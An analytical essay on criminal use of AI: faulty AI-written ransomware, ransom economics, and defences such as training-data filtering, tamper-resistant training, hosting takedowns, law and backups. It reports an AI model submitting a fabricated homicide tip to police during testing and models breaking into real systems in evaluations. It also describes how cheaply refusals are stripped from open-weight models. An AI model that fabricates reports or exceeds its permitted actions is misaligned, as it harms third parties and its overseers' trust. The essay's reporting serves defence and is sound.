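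These older cases make it hard to blame AI for the faults in VECT and Sicarii. Showing that AI has made such mistakes more common would require comparing the share of new ransomware programs that lose their keys before and after criminals began coding with models. None of the reports on these five cases includes that comparison. AI could also increase the number of faulty programs without increasing their share, by helping people who couldn't have written ransomware on their own to produce a program that runs.

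The published cases also probably overrepresent errors that hurt victims. A company that discovers that paying the ransom is useless has good reason to announce it, because the warning helps victims. But it may keep quiet about a flaw that lets victims recover their files for free, so that the gang doesn't fix it. Programs that crash on launch are seldom reported.

The cases also don't link the errors to weak safeguards. Nobody has identified the model behind the JADEPUFFER or 3AM attacks, or established that a model wrote VECT or Sicarii. The attackers in the espionage campaign used Claude with its safety training in place and lied to it about their purpose. An uncensored model might make such errors more often, especially if somebody did a poor job of removing its refusals, but no documented attack lets us test this.

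The errors most specific to language models are fabrications. A human hacker may exaggerate to impress an employer, but is unlikely to report a password that never existed and then try to use it. Few extortionists, even unskilled ones, would demand payment to an address copied from a manual.

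## Do these errors make criminal AI more harmful or less?

An error in a criminal's AI system reduces harm when it stops the attack, and increases harm when it destroys the only copy of the victim's data. The net effect depends on how often each happens and whether anyone corrects the mistake.

### Errors that stop attacks and errors that worsen them

The expected harm from errors is the number of attacks multiplied by the error rate, the share of errors that nobody corrects in time and the loss per case. In a hypothetical example, AI systems run 10,000 extortion attacks a year. In some of them, a mistake destroys data worth $50,000 that the victim could otherwise have recovered.

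| | Operators check nothing | Operators catch nine in ten errors | Operators also repair some causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Share uncorrected | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Loss per case | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected error harm | $10 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |

When a gang checks nothing, a larger share of errors gets through. The error rate also stays high over time, because a fault that nobody notices can recur in the next attack. This matters most for finished programs, because a fault like VECT's recurs every time somebody uses the program, whereas an agent that fails to save a key might save it on its next run. If a gang never looks for such a fault, it may ruin 500 victims' files, when checking could have revealed the fault after five.

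Errors also prevent harm. Suppose they stop another 3,000 of the 10,000 attacks, each of which would have cost its victim $20,000. If the attackers give up, errors prevent $60 million of harm and cause at most $10 million of it. But if nine in ten of the stopped attacks succeed on a retry, errors prevent only $6 million. With these numbers, and operators who check nothing, errors make criminal AI more harmful if more than five in six of the stopped attacks succeed on a retry.

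Agents can be very good at retrying. When JADEPUFFER's agent returned in July 2026, it failed to download its ransomware to the target. Clark reports that it then wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, correcting a failure each time, until it had a way to deliver the program. One agent on one server isn't enough to estimate a success rate. But if agents keep improving at retrying, fewer attacks will fail because of errors the agent can see. More of the remaining errors will be ones the agent doesn't notice, such as a lost key, and those mostly hurt victims.

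AI may also increase both the number of attacks and the error rate. The security company ZeroFox thinks a shortage of expertise has "very likely been the primary throttle on ransomware supply". If agents remove that limit, many of the new attackers will lack the skill to check an encryption program. Some may also use badly altered models, including ones with emergent misalignment, which would raise the error rate further.

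### What broken ransomware does to ransoms

Suppose a victim who doesn't pay will lose data worth *V* that isn't in the backups. If paying recovers the data with probability *q*, a victim who cares only about money should pay at most *qV*. If *V* is $100,000 and *q* is 0.90, the limit is $90,000.

Suppose a fifth of ransomware is broken and never restores data, while the rest restores it nine times in ten. A victim who can't tell which kind has struck should expect a recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.90, or 0.72, and pay at most $72,000 for data worth $100,000. The broken ransomware therefore reduces what gangs with working software can charge by a fifth.

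The nine-in-ten figure is realistic, or at least it used to be. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists for victims, reported for early 2019 that 96% of those who paid received a working decryption tool, and that the tools recovered 93% of the data on average. Multiplying the two gives 89%. The figure of one fifth broken is only an assumption.

Coveware found that 23% of victims paid a ransom in the third quarter of 2025, down from 85% in early 2019. In a survey that the security company Sophos published in June 2025, 49% of organisations whose data had been encrypted had paid. Coveware's figure is lower partly because it includes cases where the attackers only stole data. Neither figure shows that victims have stopped trusting decryption tools, since better backups would also reduce payments. Much of the decline also came before ChatGPT existed, so faults in AI-written code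 can't have caused that part.

Many gangs steal data as well as encrypting it, and threaten to publish it. Their victims may pay for silence even if they doubt they will get a working key. If silence is worth $60,000 to the victim in the example, that doubt lowers the most the victim should pay from $150,000 to $132,000, a drop of 12%, compared with 20% if the victim were paying only for recovery. Mascellino notes that JADEPUFFER's new ransomware has no way to send data out and that Sysdig found no website for publishing stolen data, so the operator can charge only for recovering the files, not for silence.

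A careless gang bears only part of the loss it causes. In a hypothetical market of 50 equal-sized gangs, ten have broken software, and victims can't tell which ones. If one of the ten repairs its software, *q* rises by 0.90 / 50, or 0.018, and every gang can charge each victim another $1,800. With 20 paying victims each a year, that gang gains $36,000 a year, or 2% of the total benefit, while the other 49 gain about $1.76 million between them.

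That is a weak motive compared with the total at stake, but $36,000 in extra ransoms would easily justify an afternoon spent testing the software by encrypting and decrypting some large files. So the split between gangs can't fully explain why one would sell broken software. More likely, the developers don't know how to test it, don't expect to be in business for long, or never thought of testing it.

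The motive is much stronger if victims can identify the gang. Once a security company announces that a particular program destroys files, a well-advised victim won't pay for its key, and the gang that made the mistake loses most of the money. Gangs that do restore files lose less. The careless gang could escape its reputation by changing its name, but it would also lose whatever trust the old name had earned.

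### Dishonest markets

Criminals cheated each other long before they had AI. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio examined online chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools. Buyers couldn't check the goods or get refunds, and a seller with a bad reputation could change names. Many sellers, known as rippers, took the money and delivered nothing.

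The two Microsoft researchers argue that cheats drive out honest sellers, an idea they borrow from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. In one example, a stolen card number costs $1.00 to obtain, sells for $1.25 and earns the buyer $1.50. If cheats supply half the numbers on offer and theirs are worthless, a number is worth only 75 cents to a buyer on average. That is less than an honest seller's cost, so honest trade stops even though both sides would gain from it.

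Herley and Florêncio describe cheating as a tax on every purchase. Suppose that a card number sells for $3.50, that a genuine one lets the buyer steal $35 on average, and that buyers insist on doubling their money. They will then accept a market in which 80% of the numbers are worthless. Of every 1,000 sold, honest sellers receive $700 and cheats $2,800. These figures only illustrate the theory, since none of the studies Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale. Each cheat has little reason to hold back, because the others would carry on, so cheating grows beyond the level that would earn cheats the most as a group.

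A gang with broken ransomware damages victims' trust just as a ripper would, even if it meant to deliver. But while criminals on the chat channels could avoid cheats by returning to sellers who had treated them well, a ransom victim doesn't choose the attacker and hopes never to deal with one again. Handing over a key also costs a gang almost nothing once the data is encrypted, so it can accept a low offer from a suspicious victim. Distrust therefore lowers ransoms without necessarily stopping payments.

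Distrust could still discourage future attacks. Suppose an attack costs $6,000 and one victim in ten pays the full *qV*, with *V* still at $100,000. An attack then brings in $9,000 on average when *q* is 0.90 and $7,200 when it is 0.72. Attacks become unprofitable when *q* falls below 0.60, which would happen once more than a third of ransomware was broken. Errors would then protect later victims, even though they hurt current ones. Cheap AI weakens this protection, because if agents cut the cost of an attack to $600, attacks remain profitable until *q* falls below 0.06.

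Criminals who make little or no money still do harm. Herley and Florêncio cite a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and made 28 sales, worth $2,731.88 in total. Everyone else had to pay for computers and filters, and lost time to the spam. Herley and Florêncio argue that newcomers keep arriving anyway, partly because security companies exaggerate how much money criminals make. An unskilled extortionist with an AI agent could earn nothing and still destroy a company's records.

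### Do criminals repair their errors?

JADEPUFFER's operator seems to have fixed at least the errors that could have cost money. In the earlier attack, the agent never saved the encryption key, and the ransom note probably gave a stranger's payment address. The new software, ENCFORGE, encrypts the key with a public key built into the program, so whoever holds the matching private key can recover it. The new ransom note contains no payment address and tells victims to email for instructions.

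Clark also describes signs of more careful engineering. The program can resume after an interruption without encrypting the same file twice, which would corrupt it. The agent's final script included a trial run that encrypted nothing, then a real run, then a count of the locked files. These precautions all concern encryption. An operator can confirm within seconds that files are locked, but may not discover a fault in decryption until a victim pays, unless they test for it.

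Repairing the key reduces the harm caused by error but makes the intended harm more profitable. ENCFORGE targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which Clark estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. (Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, so the estimate may be high.) A victim who pays for a working key loses the ransom instead of the data, but the payment also gives the operator money to attack someone else.

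Publicity may not have prompted the repair. The operator kept the same contact address, which Sysdig had already published. A victim who searched for it could have read about the lost key, so the operator either hadn't read Sysdig's report or didn't worry about reputation. Work on ENCFORGE may also have begun well before the earlier attack became public. The "three-week development cycle" that ZeroFox describes is roughly the time between Sysdig's two reports, so it doesn't show when the work began.

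VECT's developers did worse, releasing version 2.0 in February 2026 without fixing the fault that ruins large files. Check Point Research published a precise description of the fault in April, warning victims not to pay but also telling the gang what was wrong with its software.

VECT is a better test than JADEPUFFER of whether publicity makes criminals repair their errors, because we know when its developers could first have read about the fault. If a later version saved all four nonces and changed little else, Check Point's report would be the obvious explanation. A later version with new features and the same fault would suggest that the developers cared more about attracting affiliates than about restoring files.

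### A careful operator's mistake

Anthropic has far more reason than a criminal to look for errors that hurt other people, yet it still took months to find one such error. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending information to the police. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene.

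The page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

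Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its own account on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

In terms of the formula, the spam filter caught this error in time, not Anthropic. Anthropic could then only reduce the chance of a repeat. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and said it was changing the model's training. If an error does its damage immediately, such as deleting a database, finding it 72 days later would also help only future victims.

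Even a very large search can miss things or take a long time to find them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 records of the model's work and overlooked a set that contained another break-in. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further incidents as serious as the break-ins. Anthropic published these results 19 days before it found the false tip, which may have been outside the records searched or may have looked minor beside a break-in.

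A criminal operator would probably have behaved differently at nearly every step:

| Step | What Anthropic did | What a criminal would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Banned several risky actions but forgot about forms | Ban actions that could expose the operator or spoil the crime |
| Searching the records | Looked for harm to outsiders, and found the tip late | Look for stolen passwords and failed attacks |
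| Telling the people affected | Notified the police nine days after finding the tip | Tell nobody, because a warning could help investigators |
| Preventing a repeat | Cut off internet access in internal tests and changed the training | Carry on, unless the error cost money or attracted attention |

A false police tip is one of the errors a criminal would most want to prevent, because it gives the police a reason to find out who sent it. A false accusation sent to a victim's employer would worry the criminal less. Criminals can therefore protect themselves and still leave most errors that hurt other people uncorrected.

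Anthropic's openness may not have been entirely voluntary. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure. A company also has customers and a reputation to protect, so outside pressure may explain part of the difference between the two columns.

The comparison is between one real company and an imagined criminal, so it can't show how much more harm a criminal's errors do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of the real error and similar cases as minimal. The case also doesn't show that removing safety training causes such errors, since the model that invented the tip still had its safety training. If a criminal found and quietly fixed a similar mistake, there would be no announcement to compare with Anthropic's.

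## What limits the harm?

If criminals don't correct the errors that hurt other people, somebody else has to limit the damage. Developers can act before they release a model. Afterwards it is up to hosting sites, AI companies, the police and the victims. Developers have the best chance of limiting the harm a criminal can do with a local model, because nobody can add a safeguard to a copy that is already on somebody else's computer.

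### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that wasn't trained on text about a subject can't help much with it, even if it doesn't refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology related to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. Their filter first searched each document for specialist terms, and about 92% of documents had too few to need a closer look. In one version, a small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

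The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one test of the biology. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier defences usually failed within several hundred.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands, but suggest that the real obstacle may be finding the right texts. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to produce, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material.

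That obstacle disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The models got worse at viral proteins but stayed about as good at others. Further training on the omitted sequences, which come from a public database, restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing. Offenders who make abuse imagery are in a similar position, since they already collect the images a careful developer would leave out.

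A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second defence, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. They add that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model.

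Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. A model needs particular documents to learn how a virus spreads, but it can learn to be rude or deceitful from almost anything. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model whose training data had been filtered for toxic text was not consistently harder to retrain than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering would therefore do little about fraudulent emails, and it may not do much about hacking either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai made GLM-5.2 much better at hacking by rewarding it for completing practice tasks, without training a new model from scratch. The skill grew more than Z.ai had intended, and there was no obvious set of documents Z.ai could have left out. The best evidence for filtering therefore concerns biological weapons, which none of the documented crimes involved.

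### Training that resists removal

Developers can also train a model to be bad at a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting the next token in those documents.

They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model's predictions of medical papers back to normal. Among models with about a billion parameters, one protected only by data filtering needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with the extra suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The ratio was only three in their smallest model, so the method may work even better in large models.

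The training still takes very little computation in absolute terms. It needs roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so 2.09 million tokens and 1.03 billion parameters come to about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations. A data-centre chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in about half a minute. The model still did worse on medical questions after its predictions had been restored. But the method would have to become far more effective in large models before the amount of training needed would deter a criminal.

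*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar trend. Its method removes individual medical words, rather than whole documents, from the training data. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method that suppresses knowledge after training.

Attempts to make refusals hard to remove have been less successful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a test of general knowledge. For every model, the best attack produced answers that scored above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter.

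Five of the 21 models came with defences against the removal of their safeguards. The most effective defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. When the researchers applied seven defences to other models, two left Llama models scoring 0.07 to 0.09 on the general knowledge test, roughly what random guessing would achieve. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, and criminals would have little reason to download it.

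Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful and training stopped after at most 64 steps. One reduced a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might protect a lawful company whose data contains a few bad examples, but a criminal can keep training. Hossain and colleagues also found that training on entirely harmless data can weaken refusals, so a company can lose some of its safeguards by accident.

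### Delaying the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by the journalists Baptista and Chen, believes that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai gave selected partners early access. It also described several safeguards: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and safety training.

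Only the safety training is built into the weights. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own computers, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model. The blogger jyn (2026) notes in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that a copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash without refusals was available about a week after that model's release and runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000.

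A delay can still help defenders find and repair flaws first. Z.ai offered to scan open-source software and claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. Those defenders had about five months before an open-weight model caught up.

Two weeks is much shorter, and after a flaw is found, someone still has to write a repair and everyone who uses the software has to install it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to security emergencies. Lambert sees that strain partly as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix things. But Z.ai's count of flaws does not show how many users were safe by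 the time the weights came out.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their best hacking models to approved customers for as long as they choose. Z.ai argues that this leaves small security teams and volunteers dependent on a few companies. The complaint is fair, but Z.ai could have addressed it almost as well by delaying its release longer and giving more of those teams early access.

### What hosting sites remove

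Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. Lin and colleagues read the policy as forbidding uncensored models in general, but a model that answers every request wasn't necessarily designed for crime.

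In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for attacks. It left up another uncensored GLM-5.3 by the same person, as well as other people's models advertised for hacking, including one whose creators claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others. A possible reason, given by Lin and colleagues, is that the site acts only when users report a model. If removal depends on the advertising, a creator could keep the same model online by giving it a duller name.

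Removing a model from a site doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other sites. But a site can still make these models less convenient to get. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everybody is different. The size of the files also helps. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so even a copy compressed to one byte per parameter takes up about 750 gigabytes. Somebody has to pay to store and distribute that, which might deter a bored teenager, though an extortion gang could manage it.

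People who make uncensored models argue that refusing less doesn't make a model criminal. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool "turns a model into an answering machine". SC Media (2026) reports on a company that sells access to uncensored models for security work. The company's co-founder says that defenders need to imitate attackers quickly and that other models refuse to help. A critic, Andrew Yoon, likens such models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. The company lets customers add their own moderation. Robust identity checks would have been the obvious response to Yoon's concern, but the company had not yet introduced them.

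After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards hindered the work. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 instead. This is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need uncensored models, because GLM-5.2 apparently worked without anybody removing its safety training.

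Open-weight models also have benefits that don't depend on removing refusals. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that nobody can withdraw or change a model that its users have downloaded, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the best case for open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands (Newsroom America, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*). A site could preserve these benefits and still remove models whose creators advertise them for attacks. Andrew Arditi, whose research made refusals easy to remove, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about whether to allow uncensored models.

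### Banning accounts and tracing sellers

An AI company can trace wrapper services more easily than individual criminals, because one search of its records for a seller's hidden instructions can find every account that uses them. The company can also buy a subscription to a service, send an unusual sentence through it, and search its own records for that sentence.

Outside researchers are often the first to alert a company to misuse, as Trend Micro did when it told Google about Xanthorox. Microsoft went further in December 2024 by suing a group that had stolen customers' access keys to its OpenAI service. The group had got round the safeguards and resold access to people who made harmful images, including sexual ones of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the people it accused, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong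 and Vietnam.

A ban costs a seller some money and angers some customers, but it rarely ends the business. Sellers can open or steal another account, or change suppliers. Kriminal's website listed several AI companies, so losing access to one would not necessarily have shut the service down. A seller can also move to an open-weight model, where there is no account to ban. Bans may therefore make some of the trade harder to detect.

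Bans, refusals and filters together still seem to make misuse harder for beginners, as the forum study by Hughes and colleagues suggests. Better open-weight models will weaken this effect, though skilled criminals will probably benefit before beginners do.

### The law

**European Union.** The AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's model can also count as its developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If that figure is unknown, the threshold can be as low as a third of 10²³ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

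Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the thresholds at which modifiers take on duties. Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Even if each chip ran at 10¹⁵ calculations per second without a pause, the total would be 7.9 × 10²¹ calculations, under a quarter of the lowest threshold. Suppressing refusals without further training takes even less. The duties on modifiers therefore apply to almost nobody who makes an uncensored model, and make more sense for companies that rebuild a model on a large scale. The original developers do have duties, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, which could include someone removing the safeguards.

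Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Making the images was already illegal, but the new offence would cover someone who has an altered model and no images. It also covers the small add-on files that offenders trade. A general image model does not count as such a tool merely because somebody could misuse it.

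The Act also allows the government to authorise tests of whether AI models produce such images. Without authorisation, honest developers could commit a crime by running these tests. The offence is too new to judge from convictions whether it deters anybody, and police still have to find offenders who work in private.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. In April 2026 an Ohio man who had made and shared AI images of women and children became the first person convicted under it.

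Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that carry users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. This gives victims a quick remedy against a large social network. But the Act doesn't ban the tools or stop people from making images of adults in private, and thousands of people can save a copy within 48 hours.

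### What victims can do

Backups protect against ransomware whether or not the attacker's software works. If a company can restore its records, it does not need to buy them back, and a lost decryption key does not matter much. But in a 2024 Sophos survey, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. At least one copy should therefore be offline, or in storage that nobody can change for a fixed period. The company should also practise restoring it, since an untested backup may be empty or out of date.

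Before paying, a victim without backups should test whether the gang can recover the data, and should choose the test files. Any fair test would have exposed the lost keys in the Sicarii and JADEPUFFER attacks. VECT would have passed a test on small files but failed on a file larger than 128 kilobytes. A large file with no confidential content is best, because the gang may refuse to decrypt a valuable file for free. The victim should also ask for a sample from each important database, in case the attacker deleted some of them and encrypted only the rest.

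Searching for the ransomware's name can also help, since security companies publish warnings about programs that destroy data. The website No More Ransom, which Europol helps to run, offers free recovery tools for some older ransomware. Victims should keep a copy of the encrypted files even if they pay, because the gang's decryption tool may damage the files, as Ryuk's did, and researchers sometimes find a way to recover them later.

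Backups can't undo the theft of private data or help victims of fraud or fake images. Adults who fear that someone will spread an intimate image of them can use StopNCII, a free service. It computes a digital fingerprint of the image on the person's own device, so they don't have to send the image to anyone. Participating companies use the fingerprint to find copies, but the service doesn't cover other sites.

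### Whom each measure reaches

| Measure | Criminal with a local model | Seller of a wrapper service | Lawful company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Yes, unless they can obtain the missing data | Yes, if the supplier filtered its data | Yes |
| Training that resists removal | Barely, so far | No, because a jailbreak leaves the model unaltered | Perhaps, against accidental damage |
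| Delaying the weights | Until release | Only if the developer also restricts its hosted version | Until release, unless it is a partner |
| Removing models from hosting sites | Slightly, because copies remain elsewhere | Rarely, because most use mainstream models | Yes, if it relies on the site |
| Account bans and tracing | No | Yes, until they find another account or supplier | Yes, if it uses someone else's model |
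| EU duties for modifiers | No, because removal takes too little computing | No | Only if it retrains a model on a very large scale |
| British offence for abuse-image tools | Yes, if police find them | Yes, if they adapted the service for such images | Yes |
| US Take It Down Act | Only if they publish images | Only if they publish images | Yes, if it carries users' posts |
| Backups and recovery tests | Reduce the damage from ransomware | Reduce the damage if customers use ransomware | Not relevant to most of its harms |
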